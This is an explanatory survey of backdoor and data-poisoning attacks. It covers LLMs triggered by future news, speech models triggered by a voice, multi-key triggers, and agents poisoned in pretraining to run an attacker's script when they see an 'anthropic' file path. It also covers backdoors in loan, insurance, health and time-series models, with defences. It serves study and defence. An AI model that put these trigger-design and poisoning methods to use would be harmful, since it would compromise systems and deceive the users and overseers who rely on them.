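*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery et al., 2024) describes backdoors that respond to news headlines about events after the model's training data ended, rather than to an explicit date. The model has to infer that a headline is new to it, and simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity could separate past from future events with about 90% accuracy. This trigger is less precise than a stated year, because a surprising headline from before the cutoff might look new, while a predictable one from after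 it might not. Training on helpful and harmless answers removed these backdoors more effectively than it removed backdoors triggered by simple phrases, although the difference was smaller in the larger model tested.

### The sound of a voice

To make one person's voice a trigger regardless of what they say, Krčo and colleagues first trained each speech model to tell 251 speakers apart. They then trained it to give the target output for that person's voice, using two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech. Other people's speech kept its correct transcripts in the training data.

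A backdoor triggered by a speaker's voice works better for some voices than others. On Whisper-medium, a transcription model, the backdoor replaced the transcript in 90.2% of clips of the main target, the actor Judi Dench. For four other actors, the rate ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%. A subtler change to the transcript was harder to learn. The model reversed the meaning of Dench's sentences, by adding or removing a "not", in 35% of the clips where this was possible.

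A backdoor triggered by one person's voice can misfire on similar voices. For one target, Naomi Watts, it misfired on 10.9% of clips from the 16 most similar speakers. An average can also hide that a few speakers account for most of the misfires. On Whisper-large, the backdoor triggered by Dench's voice misfired on 22 of 320 clips, or about 7%, from speakers with the same accent. All 22 came from two people, and made up more than half of their 40 clips.

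Background noise reduced the success rate for Dench's voice from 90.2% to 81.4%, but limiting the audio to telephone frequencies reduced it to 53.2%. The telephone result varied widely between training runs.

### Several keys at once

An attacker can make a trigger rarer by splitting it into several keys that must all be present. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the Composite Backdoor Attack, which puts keys in different parts of the prompt, such as the instruction and the text it applies to, so a key's position matters as well as its wording. Poisoning 3% of the training data gave this attack a 100% success rate on Llama-7B. The paper also describes an attack that spreads the keys over several turns of a conversation, for example by mentioning a bank in one turn and a robbery in another.

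As with three random words, the chances of independent keys multiply. If the keys tend to occur together, the calculation has to use the chance of each key given the ones already present:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose each key appears in one conversation in 1,000. The last column of the table shows the case where each extra key appears in half of the conversations that contain the earlier ones.

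| Number of keys | Accidental hits per million, independent keys | Accidental hits per million, related keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 500 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 250 |

With three related keys, accidental triggering is 250,000 times as common as predicted by a calculation that assumes the keys are independent. If the keys always occur together, adding more doesn't reduce accidental triggering. "Bank" and "robbery", for example, are clearly related. If "robbery" appeared in one conversation in 10,000 and 30% of those also mentioned a bank, the pair would appear in 30 conversations per million, almost as often as "petrichor" in WildChat.

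The calculations also assume that the backdoor activates only when every key is present, which requires training the model on partial triggers, as with the three-word trigger for film reviews. Requiring several keys also makes the trigger harder to use. An attacker who can edit a web page that an agent will read may be unable to put a second key in the developer's instructions.

### A file path that triggers an agent

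The triggers above mostly rely on poisoned fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could plant a backdoor through pretraining text alone and have it survive everything the developer does afterwards. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then turned the models into agents that write terminal commands, using clean data for fine-tuning on examples, preference training and reinforcement learning.

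The target output was a command that would download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's machines. The other was a rare string of punctuation marks that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining text. The table shows the results at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

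| Model and trigger | Requests where at least one of 32 attempts gave the command | Average success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, file path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, file path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion parameters, file path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 4 billion parameters, rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% is not the chance that the agent gives the command in a single attempt. The researchers ran each request 32 times and counted it as a success if the command appeared at least once. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the result would be:

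share of requests with at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)³²

If every request had the same 8% chance of producing the command on each attempt, about 93% of requests would produce it at least once in 32 attempts. The measured per-attempt rate was 50.9%, and if that rate had applied equally to every request, practically all of them would have produced the command at least once. About 7% never did, so the backdoor worked often on some requests and rarely or never on others. The rare string's results were even more uneven, since it never worked on 90% of requests and worked in about 17% of attempts on the rest. Counting any success in 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker whose trigger comes up many times, but a single user's risk is closer to the per-attempt rate.

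The finished agents never gave the command on a separate set of ordinary terminal requests. On the tasks used to test the rare string, they gave it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the string was absent. Models trained without poison never gave it, even when the trigger was present.

The comparison between the two triggers is less clear because the requests around them also differed. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a natural step. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. Some of the path's advantage may therefore come from the request around it. The researchers also did not test setup requests that contained other companies' paths, which would be the most informative look-alikes.

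The model had learned a general pattern that extended to paths absent from the poisoned documents. At 4 billion parameters, after the first stage of fine-tuning, the backdoor worked on 92.0% of requests with new paths and 92.2% of requests with paths from the poisoned documents, again counting a request if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the victim's folder names, but the backdoor could also activate by accident outside the targeted company. For example, Anthropic's programming library installs into a folder with the company's name on other developers' computers.

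The successful poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix. When the documents contained sample conversations with an agent that followed the rule, the path trigger worked on only 3.2% of requests. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of response but not a learned "fact".

This backdoor needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250. Hu and colleagues' attack failed at all three model sizes with 250 documents. With 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests in the largest model, or 0.07% of attempts, in a single training run. The 0.1% poisoning rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents. Success rose with model size, but the three models were small, so the trend is weak evidence about systems hundreds of times larger.

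### Compared with a fixed string

A rare string is easy to use as a trigger and seldom appears by accident, but a filter can find it. Triggers based on style, topic, date or context look more normal, but they are more likely to appear by accident or harder for an attacker to control.

| Trigger | Main cause of accidental firing | What the attacker does at the time of use | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
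| Rare fixed string | The string itself or a close variant | Inserts the string | Word filters and searches of the text |
| Sentence structure or style | Natural text with the same structure or style | Rewrites the whole text | Unusual grammar or style |
| Topic | Questions on nearby topics | Nothing | Tests on many topics |
| Date or news | Text about other periods | Waits | Tests with changed dates or invented news |
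| Voice | People who sound similar | Nothing | Tests with many speakers |
| Several keys | Keys that tend to occur together | Places every key, unless they occur naturally | Tests that combine the right keys |
| Ordinary file path | The same name on other machines | Nothing | Checks on the agent's commands |

A filter that removes odd words finds few to remove when the trigger is a sentence's structure. In the *Hidden Killer* experiments, one defence cut the success rate of inserted triggers to about 50%, while the structural trigger's rate stayed above 90%. Defenders can look for unusual grammar instead, and *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* notes that rare structures can reveal the attack. A transcript does not record how the speaker sounded, so it contains no evidence of a voice trigger. Deleting every "anthropic" path from an agent's input would break legitimate work.

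Some defences work without finding the trigger. Das and colleagues tested CleanGen, which compares the suspect model's word choices with those of a second model and replaces suspicious words. It brought most biased answers close to normal without lowering general-knowledge scores, but it requires a trustworthy second model and roughly twice the memory. CROW, which retrains the suspect model to make its internal activity more consistent, left much of Virtual Prompt Injection's bias in place and reduced the model's general knowledge.

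Further training on clean data had mixed results against the voice trigger. On Whisper-medium, it cut the attack's success rate to 2.3% or less for both speakers that Krčo and colleagues tested, even when the new data contained none of the target's speech. On Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the same training sometimes left most of the backdoor intact, and for one speaker the success rate fell only from 50.9% to 45.7%. Disguising the voice before transcription worked well unless the attacker had included disguised recordings in the poisoned data, which restored success rates to between 53% and 99%.

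For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, for example by requiring human approval for risky ones or running the agent with few permissions. A rule against running scripts from unapproved servers would block their target output whichever trigger produced it, but it would not catch a slanted answer or a subtle flaw in code.

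## Unusual values and combinations in financial and other tables

A lender's table typically has one row per loan and one column per fact about it, such as the borrower's income, the interest rate or the loan's purpose. A trigger in a table is an unusual value in one column or a particular combination of values in several. Lenders and insurers can use models trained on such tables to judge whether a borrower will repay, what to charge a customer and which claims to check for fraud, so an attacker could profit directly from the target output.

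### What a table denies the attacker

Pixels all share one range of values, but each column in a table has its own. Adding 20 to a pixel's value brightens it slightly. Adding 20 to a borrower's age may leave the record plausible, while adding 20 to the number of children makes it implausible.

Categorical columns restrict the attacker further because each record can hold only one category per column. Software often converts a column such as "home ownership" into several yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which must be "yes". A trigger that marked a borrower as both an owner and a renter would create an impossible record. The attacker also can't change a category slightly, because there are no values between "owner" and "renter".

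Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* that the order of columns in a table carries no meaning, so an attacker cannot spread a pattern over adjacent values as in an image. A few columns may also dominate the prediction, and changing one of them can produce the target output even in a model with no backdoor.

Simple validation rules reject many impossible records, such as one with a negative income. Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, give the example of an insurance customer aged 200. They add that even a plausible value may be useless to the attacker, because a customer who misstates their age to match a trigger could invalidate their contract.

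Tables do give the attacker one advantage, because people can often see that a picture looks odd, but few will read thousands of rows of numbers. Pleiter and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed measure of how noticeable a change to a table is.

### One value outside the normal range

The simplest trigger for a table is an out-of-bounds value, which lies outside the range seen in clean data. Pleiter and colleagues set it a tenth of the range above the maximum:

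δ = max + 0.1 × (max − min)

If interest rates in the clean data run from 5% to 30%, the trigger is the maximum plus a tenth of the range, 30 + 0.1 × 25, or 32.5%. No clean record contains that value, so by the rarity bound the trigger need not reduce clean accuracy.

A range check finds such a value immediately, as long as the limits come from trusted data or the lender's own rules. If the software calculates the limits from the poisoned table, the maximum becomes 32.5% and the trigger passes the check.

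### Common values in a rare combination

An in-bounds trigger uses only values that already occur in clean data. For their main version, Pleiter and colleagues set each of three columns to its most common value. No single value looks suspicious alone, but the combination has to be rare.

Suppose a table holds 100,000 loans. The commonest loan amount appears in 30% of records, the commonest income in 20% and the commonest interest rate in 10%. If the columns were independent, the share of records with all three would be:

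0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.006

That is 600 loans, which is far too many for a trigger that should never appear by accident. But this figure is correct only if the columns are independent, and in a loan table they are not. The real number could be anywhere from zero, if the lender never offers that rate on loans of that size, to 10,000, if every loan at that rate also has the other two values. The attacker therefore has to count the matches. Pleiter and colleagues counted and found no clean record with their combination.

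A combination that never appears in a sample may still occur in the full data, especially if the sample is small. An attacker who can inspect only 1,000 records could miss a combination that occurs 3,000 times in a million.

Common values also teach the model not to respond to part of the trigger alone, because each one appears in many clean records with correct labels. Yang and colleagues had to add partial triggers to their film reviews to get this effect, but a table already contains them. Pleiter and colleagues think this is also why an attack with common values needs more poisoned examples than one with an out-of-bounds value.

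### How much poison the two kinds need

Pleiter and colleagues tested both kinds of trigger on four public datasets, only one of them financial. They also made an artificial dataset of 100,000 records to study the choice of column.

| Dataset | What the model classifies | Records | Numerical and categorical columns | Classes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Loan outcomes | 589,000 | 60 and 8 | 2 | 66–67% |
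| HIGGS | Particle collisions | 11 million | 28 and 0 | 2 | 76–79% |
| CovType | Types of forest | 581,000 | 10 and 44 | 7 | 94–96% |
| SDSS | Objects in the sky | 100,000 | 41 and 0 | 3 | 98–99% |

The main targets were TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer, three neural networks designed for tables. The team also attacked DeepFM, another neural network, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Banks often prefer decision trees to neural networks because regulators require decisions that people can explain.

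| Trigger | Poisoning rate needed for a success rate near 100% |
|---|---|
| One column, out-of-bounds value | At most 3% even in the least effective column, with one exception |
| Three columns, minimum or maximum values | At most 0.4%, except for SAINT on SDSS |
| Three columns, median or most common values | At most 3% in most cases |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. In-bounds triggers were weakest when they used the mean of each column. With the most common values, SAINT on SDSS reached an average attack success rate of only 90% at a poisoning rate of 3%. Pleiter and colleagues suggest that the model was too large for such a small dataset.

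Minimum and maximum values probably work well because they often lie where clean data are sparse, and the statistical theory described earlier predicts that triggers work better there. They also pass a range check. The team still preferred the most common values for its main attack, on the intuition that an inspector is less likely to notice them. The two choices can coincide, as in a column that counts past bankruptcies, where zero is the minimum and almost certainly the most common value.

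A success rate near 100% on HIGGS overstates the backdoor's effect. Pleiter and colleagues report that their common-value trigger already made a clean model predict the target class in most cases.

Using two or three out-of-bounds columns instead of one slightly reduced the amount of poison needed. Above a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the extra columns usually made no difference because one was already enough. The attack also worked on XGBoost, where most versions reached a 100% success rate with very little poison. Results were less predictable on DeepFM, where the success rate ranged from 81% to 99% across five runs on the loan data with common values and 3% poison.

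A clean-label attack that used an out-of-bounds value in a single column succeeded more than 90% of the time in most experiments. Clean-label attacks on images often weaken the image's other features, but this one left the record's other features alone. It needed more poisoned records than the attack that changed labels. On CovType, TabNet learned the trigger from 37 mislabelled records, but the clean-label version took 121 for a similar result. SAINT often failed to learn the clean-label trigger when there were more than two classes.

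### Which columns make good triggers

The choice of trigger column mattered only at very low poisoning rates, where the worst column could need at least twenty times as much poisoned data as the best. Pleiter and colleagues found that columns with a tall, narrow distribution made better triggers than columns with evenly spread values.

Their formula may explain part of this. Suppose two columns both run from 0 to 100 with a mean of 50, so that the out-of-bounds value is 110 in each. If the values in one column are evenly spread, its standard deviation is about 29, and 110 is about 2 standard deviations above the mean. If the other column has a standard deviation of 5, 110 is 12 standard deviations above the mean. The team divided each column by its standard deviation before training, so the same formula would give a much stronger trigger in the second column.

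Researchers disagree about whether the trigger column should be important, meaning one that a clean model relies on heavily. In *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), unimportant columns worked much better. Xie and colleagues used federated learning, as in the green-car experiment, and divided loan records by US state among 51 participants. Three attackers each poisoned their own data by setting two columns to values above the maximum. The full six-column trigger never appeared in anyone's training data, but it worked on the combined model.

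Twenty rounds of training after the attack, a trigger placed in six unimportant columns still succeeded 85.7% of the time, while a trigger placed in six important columns never did. The unimportant columns included bankruptcies, tax liens and overdue accounts, and the important ones included the outstanding debt and the size of the last payment.

Pleiter and colleagues, who trained each model centrally, found no consistent effect of column importance across their datasets. Triggers worked better in more important columns on HIGGS and on the artificial data, where all columns had similar distributions. On the loan data, SAINT and FT-Transformer often learned the trigger more easily in less important columns, as Xie and colleagues would predict.

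Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The 85.7% figure is about how long a backdoor lasts while honest participants keep training, which probably changes the model's use of important columns most. Pleiter and colleagues measured how little poison a model needs to learn the trigger. This difference doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Xie and colleagues' triggers in unimportant columns also did better in the round of the attack.

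The distribution of values in the columns could explain some of that remaining difference. Most borrowers presumably have no tax liens or recent bankruptcies, so the values in these unimportant columns vary very little. Xie and colleagues compared only one group of important columns with one group of unimportant ones, so their results can't separate the effect of importance from that of distribution. The results on artificial data, which control for distribution, favour important columns, but only for a model trained in one place.

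### Triggers that include categories

Most earlier attacks on tables changed only numerical columns. In November 2025, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, extended them to categories by giving each category a number based on how often it occurs:

r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

Here c is the number of records in the category, and c_max is the number in the most common category. If 50 borrowers own their home, 30 rent and 20 live with family, "own" becomes 0, "rent" becomes 20/49, or 0.41, and "family" becomes 30/49, or 0.61. Small offsets give equally common categories different values.

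Once every column is numerical, the attacker can search for one set of shifts that pushes records towards the target class on a model the attacker has trained. The search also favours values close to the most common ones. CatBack then limits each shifted number to its normal range, rounds each category to the nearest real one and converts the table back to its original form. Every record gets the same shifts, but the resulting values depend on the record's original values.

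Tajalli and colleagues used the same three transformers and XGBoost to compare CatBack with Pleiter and colleagues' common-value trigger and with a trigger that puts random valid values in about 8% of the columns. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the four models, with a poisoning rate of 2% for CatBack.

| Dataset | Random values | Common values | CatBack |
|---|---|---|---|
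| Census income | 53–100% | 2–19% | 93–100% |
| Bank marketing | 73–100% | 24–99% | 88–100% |
| Credit-card fraud | 100% | 97–100% | 95–100% |
| CovType | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HIGGS | 100% | 94–100% | 100% |

CatBack has an advantage only on the two smallest datasets, which are also two of the three with categorical features. But with XGBoost, random values did slightly better than CatBack on both datasets.

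The common-value trigger may have failed on the census data because its combination of values was not rare. That table has only five numerical columns, and in some, such as capital gains, most people have a value of zero. If many clean records contained the whole trigger, their correct labels would conflict with the poisoned ones.

Some of CatBack's success would probably occur without any poisoning, as with other triggers found by optimisation. In the credit-card data, 99.8% of the transactions are legitimate, so when "legitimate" is the target output, a success rate of 99.9% is informative only if the tester measures it on fraudulent transactions alone.

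An attacker with access to only 10% of the data did nearly as well on the larger datasets. On the bank marketing dataset, which has just 11,162 records, the success rate fell to between 52% and 83%.

### Insurance claims and insurance fraud

Kühlem and colleagues, several of whom work for the German insurer Debeka, studied a more realistic attacker who adds a few believable records to an insurer's data. They attacked neural networks and boosted trees on two public datasets and got very different results.

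The first pair of models, trained on 11,123 records, predicted how much a health-insurance customer would claim. One trigger combined a hereditary disease, a city and a job, and each poisoned record paired this combination with a low claim. Adding a single poisoned record to the training set roughly halved the model's prediction for that record.

To test whether the models had learned the combination, the team used 20 other records that shared it but differed in most other columns. The median predicted claim for these records also fell after very few additions, and the models' overall error hardly changed. Two other triggers gave similar results. But the numerical values in the 20 test records were close to those in the original, so the experiment does not show that the trigger would work for every customer.

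The second pair of models was trained on 12,335 records to detect fraudulent car-insurance claims. The attackers wanted fraudulent claims to pass as legitimate. Most attempts needed at least 200 copies of a poisoned record before the model classified even that exact record as legitimate. When the attackers varied the poisoned records to make them less conspicuous, none of the triggers worked reliably, even with 1,000 poisoned records added.

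The most successful trigger on the fraud data used a mistyped car make, "Mecedes", which appeared only three times in the training set. The neural network accepted the copied record after 40 additions, but usually accepted other records with the same combination only after more than 200. Changing the make greatly weakened the attack.

Kühlem and colleagues suggest several reasons why the fraud models were harder to attack. The health data had fewer columns and more rare categories that strongly influenced the prediction. The fraud models were also designed to miss as little fraud as possible, and they flagged almost half of the legitimate test claims. In training, the neural network gave each fraudulent record 16 times the weight of a legitimate one, so a poisoned record labelled "legitimate" had little influence.

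Model size had a less consistent effect. Cutting the health-insurance network from 52,291 parameters to 2,641 made no clear difference, but simpler boosted trees were harder to attack. Much more complex fraud-detection trees were far easier to attack.

The two studies' results are closer than they first appear. Two hundred records are about 1.6% of the fraud training set, less than the 3% that Pleiter and colleagues needed for triggers with common values. In their much larger loan dataset, 3% would be more than 10,000 records, which few outsiders could add.

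### Health records

Hospital tables restrict triggers further because they record the same measurements repeatedly. A patient's blood pressure can change from hour to hour but their height should not, so random noise in the height column would reveal the attack. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) drew the trigger for each measurement from its natural pattern of change over 48 hours, then scaled it to less than a third of a typical random deviation. With about 5% of the records poisoned, simple models that predicted deaths in intensive care gave the target output at least 97% of the time.

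A year later, in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used the pattern of missing values in the records as the trigger. About 57% of the values were missing, and models often receive a list of which ones. The attackers used a neural network to generate a realistic pattern, then removed or filled in values to match it. On the simplest model, the attack succeeded 98% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, compared with 3% for the earlier method. The trigger may not work on a model that ignores which values are missing. Both experiments used models that are now old, and the methods for longer sensor and price series differ.

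### What exposes a poisoned table

A range check stops only triggers that use out-of-bounds values. Removing duplicates still leaves one copy of each repeated record, and one was enough to affect the health-insurance models. Outlier tests look for records that differ from the rest, and CatBack was designed to avoid producing such records. Tajalli and colleagues tried two common tests. Isolation Forest flags records that a few random splits can separate from the others, and DBSCAN flags records that do not belong to any dense group.

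| Test and dataset | Poisoned records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest, census income | 0 of 520 | 520 of 25,528 (2%) |
| Isolation Forest, CovType | 0 of 9,296 | 9,296 of 455,513 (2%) |
| DBSCAN, census income | 94 of 520 (18%) | 14,204 of 25,528 (56%) |
| DBSCAN, CovType | 2,123 of 9,296 (23%) | 63,079 of 455,513 (14%) |

In three of the four tests, a poisoned record was less likely to be flagged than a clean one. Isolation Forest missed 520 poisoned records, and choosing records at random would have found about 10 of them. CatBack tends to use common values, which probably made the poisoned records look more typical than clean ones.

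Spectral Signatures examines the model's internal response to each record instead of the record itself. The defender runs the training data through the network and finds the direction in which the activity of a late layer varies most. If the backdoor strongly affects that layer, the poisoned records form a separate group along that direction. The method needs the training data, so a customer who receives only a finished model cannot use it. Boosted trees have no such layer, so their owner would first have to train a neural network on the same data.

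In most of Pleiter and colleagues' tests on TabNet, the method clearly separated poisoned records from clean ones. The separation was weaker for common values on CovType, and the two groups overlapped on HIGGS.

The attackers then used the values most common in the target class instead of those most common in the whole table, so the poisoned records resembled the class they were meant to join. Spectral Signatures mostly failed against this version. On CovType the poisoned group was still visible, but a class with no poisoned records showed a similar pattern, so a defender could not have told which class was poisoned. Nguyen and colleagues' molecule experiments, described earlier, had the same weakness.

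CatBack was also hard to detect this way. Tajalli and colleagues told the defender the poisoning rate and let it remove 1.5 times as many records as had been poisoned, but the method still failed in more than 75% of cases. The method worked best on the small bank-marketing dataset.

Repairing backdoored models had mixed results. Pleiter and colleagues removed neurons from an FT-Transformer that had learned a one-column trigger, then retrained it on 20,000 clean records. The attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 4.2%, and accuracy on clean data fell from 95.4% to 92.1%. The same kind of repair reduced the success rate of the CatBack attack to 0.15% on one model but left it at almost 100% on another.

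Routine retraining can also weaken a backdoor as the data change. When Tajalli and colleagues shifted the values in a quarter of the columns and retrained the models, CatBack's success rate fell to between 19% and 24% on TabNet but stayed above 91% on SAINT.

### From experiments to real lenders and insurers

None of these studies documents a backdoor attack on a deployed financial system. The closest is a test by Tajalli and colleagues on Google's AutoML, a commercial service that trains models on customers' tables. They uploaded poisoned versions of the five datasets, and the resulting models gave the target output for 97% to 100% of triggered records. The service's automatic data processing did not stop the attack, and the service gave no warning. However, the researchers controlled the data, and no lender or insurer used the models.

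For an outsider, getting records into the training data is probably harder than designing the trigger. Kühlem and colleagues describe a dishonest broker or a compromised local branch as possible routes, especially when an insurer regularly retrains its model on new cases. The attacker would also later need customers or claims that match the trigger, and would not know which columns the insurer drops before training. Kühlem and colleagues judge the risk from outsiders to be relatively low for models that an insurer uses internally, but an employee with access to the training data would face few of these obstacles.

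## Shapes and timings in sensor and price series

The rows of a time series are successive moments, so their order matters, whereas the rows of a lender's table can be shuffled without losing information because each describes a separate loan. A multivariate time series has several columns, called channels. In the invented example below, software reads three sensors on a cooling pump every minute.

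| Time | Temperature (°C) | Pressure (bar) | Flow (litres per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 60.0 | 3.0 | 40 |
| 10:01 | 60.4 | 3.1 | 41 |
| 10:02 | 60.8 | 3.2 | 42 |
| 10:03 | 60.4 | 3.1 | 41 |
| 10:04 | 60.0 | 3.0 | 40 |

A model can classify a stretch of readings, for example as "normal" or "fault", or forecast the next ones. In both cases the order of the readings gives an attacker new kinds of trigger:

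- **A short waveform.** The temperature rises for two minutes and falls for two, which draws a triangle on a chart.
- **A frequency component.** An attacker could add 0.05 bar to the pressure in every even minute and subtract 0.05 bar in every odd one. This puts a faint wave in the channel without changing its average.
- **A relation between channels.** Pressure and flow normally rise together. A few minutes in which pressure rises while flow falls could be a trigger, even if every single reading is ordinary. The relation can include a delay, such as a dip in flow ten minutes after a rise in temperature.

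A model that makes a prediction every minute makes 1,440 a day, so even a pattern found in 0.1% of ordinary windows would set off the backdoor by accident more than once a day.

### From fixed triangles to generated waveforms

According to *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), BackTransfer, an early attack on pretrained time-series models, added a triangular waveform to a series and changed its label. It was still close to an image attack, since it first converted signals such as heart recordings into images (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022, *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*). A triangle is also not especially rare, since any reading that rises and falls steadily forms one.

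Later attacks computed the trigger's waveform. TimeTrojan, from *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* (2022), finds the time steps that most influence the classifier's answer, places the trigger there and adjusts it by automated search. TrojanFlow trains a network traffic classifier together with a generator that makes a separate trigger for each stretch of traffic.

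Jiang and colleagues compared fixed and generated triggers on 13 datasets with three types of classifier. Their fixed pattern switched the first 5% of time steps between the highest and lowest values. Another trigger copied the hum that mains electricity leaves in heart recordings and repeated it along the whole series. In their own attack, TSBA, a generator makes a new waveform for each series and keeps it within 10% of the signal's range. The poisoning rate was 10% throughout. The table gives attack success rates for one of the classifiers, ResNet.

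| Task | Fixed pattern | Mains hum | Generated, attacker controls training | Generated, attacker only poisons data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats (ECG5000) | 55.6% | 75.9% | 100% | 86.2% |
| Gestures (UWave) | 46.2% | 68.5% | 99.1% | 76.7% |
| Network traffic (NetFlow) | 51.1% | 80.6% | 100% | 84.5% |
| Kick or punch | 54.3% | 75.9% | 97.1% | 75.8% |

Across all the tests, generated triggers succeeded 81.6% of the time when the attacker could only poison the data, and clean accuracy fell by about five percentage points. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop. The kick-or-punch results mean little, because even the clean models were right only 51% to 54% of the time.

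Jiang and colleagues say the fixed pattern is weak because ordinary peaks and troughs mask its steep jumps, while smooth changes along the whole signal are easier to learn. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of smoothness from that of length, since the smooth trigger covers every time step and the fixed pattern covers one in twenty.

Mains hum doesn't look suspicious because real equipment produces it, but this also makes it a poor trigger. If a clinic's recorders pick up hum, recordings of ordinary patients would set off the backdoor, and a filter that removes hum would also remove the trigger. *TrojanTime* (2025) still uses hum as one of three triggers, in an attack that backdoors an already trained classifier without its original training data.

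Other designs choose the trigger's frequency to suit the model. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) map which frequency bands a classifier is sensitive to and build the trigger in those bands. For audio, the attack in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* keeps the trigger's energy below the background noise so that nobody hears it. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack on RF Signal Classification*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2023) extend backdoors to models that classify radio signals, where developers may outsource the training.

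### Planting a shape in the future

A forecasting model outputs future values instead of a label, so the attacker's target is a shape in those values. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first backdoor attack on multivariate forecasting. Many of its tests used traffic counts from California highways, recorded every five minutes. The model takes in an hour of traffic and forecasts the next hour. The trigger spans four readings, or 20 minutes, and the target shape spans the next seven readings.

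An attacker can alter a complete recording before a classifier sees it, but a forecasting system receives each reading as it happens. The attacker must therefore choose a false reading for 10:00 using data from 9:55 or earlier. The attacker could look ahead in the historical training data, but could not produce a trigger in use if it depended on later values. BackTime therefore computes the trigger from the six readings before it. It also positions both the trigger and the target shape relative to the last genuine reading, because the attacker cannot know how busy the road will be.

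Lin and colleagues train a clean model and poison the moments where its forecasts are worst. They tested this choice by sorting moments into ten groups by forecast error and attacking each group with the same simple trigger. The attack moved forecasts towards the target shape most easily where the clean model already forecast poorly.

The attacker can choose any channels, and the main experiments used 30% of them. A network then estimates which of these channels behave alike, using only their slow movements, and generates triggers that suit related channels. Each trigger value is:

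last genuine reading + 0.2 × s × tanh(u)

Here s is the standard deviation of the training data and u is the network's output. Tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so the trigger never moves more than 0.2 standard deviations from the last genuine reading. The limit for the target shape is 0.4 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 100 cars, the limits would be 20 and 40 cars. Lin and colleagues added tanh because the network otherwise kept making its triggers larger. They also penalise triggers whose changes do not sum to roughly zero, which makes the values fluctuate like ordinary noise.

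On the traffic dataset PEMS03, the average gap between the forecast and the target shape fell from 35.6 for clean models to 17.5 for backdoored ones given the trigger. The error on ordinary forecasts rose only from 17.3 to 18.2. Generating the trigger, instead of using a random fixed one, helped some models much more than others. On FEDformer, the model used to design the triggers, a random fixed trigger left a gap of 15.7, and BackTime left 14.1. On TimesNet, the random trigger had no useful effect, while BackTime cut the gap from 28.6 to 20.8.

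Lin and colleagues poison 3% of the moments, but each poisoning event rewrites 11 readings in every attacked channel. If no events overlap, that is 33% of the readings in those channels, or about 10% of the whole dataset. Two anomaly detectors still did little better than guessing in most tests. When Xiang and colleagues later tried the same detectors on three electricity-transformer datasets, the detectors did better, ranking a poisoned stretch above a clean one 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

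### From an hour to a month

BackTime controls forecasts of 12 steps. Xiang and colleagues' attack, BadTime, works on forecasts of up to 720 steps, or 30 days of hourly readings. The effect of a small change in recent readings tends to fade over such a long forecast, so BadTime spreads its trigger over the channels and delays that matter most to the target channel.

It first uses a small attention network to estimate which channels most influence the target. For each chosen channel, it then looks for the delay δ with the highest total correlation:

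sum over training windows of correlation(channel at time t, target channel at time t + δ)

If a transformer's oil temperature followed its electrical load by 20 hours, for example, BadTime would place the load part of the trigger 20 hours before the target shape begins. The trigger's starting waveform comes from real readings that preceded a shape similar to the target. BadTime then alternately adjusts the trigger and the model, penalizing sudden jumps and values outside the channel's normal range.

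In the main experiments, the trigger changed 14 readings in each of two channels. The table shows results for TimesNet on hourly transformer data. Each figure is the average gap between the forecast and the series the attacker wanted, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Forecast length | No backdoor | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 hours | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 hours | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
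| 336 hours | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 hours | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

The target shape fills only the first 55% of each forecast, so at the longest setting the attacker controls about 396 of the 720 hours. Even so, the gap of 0.505 is about the same as the clean model's error of 0.493 on ordinary forecasts of that length.

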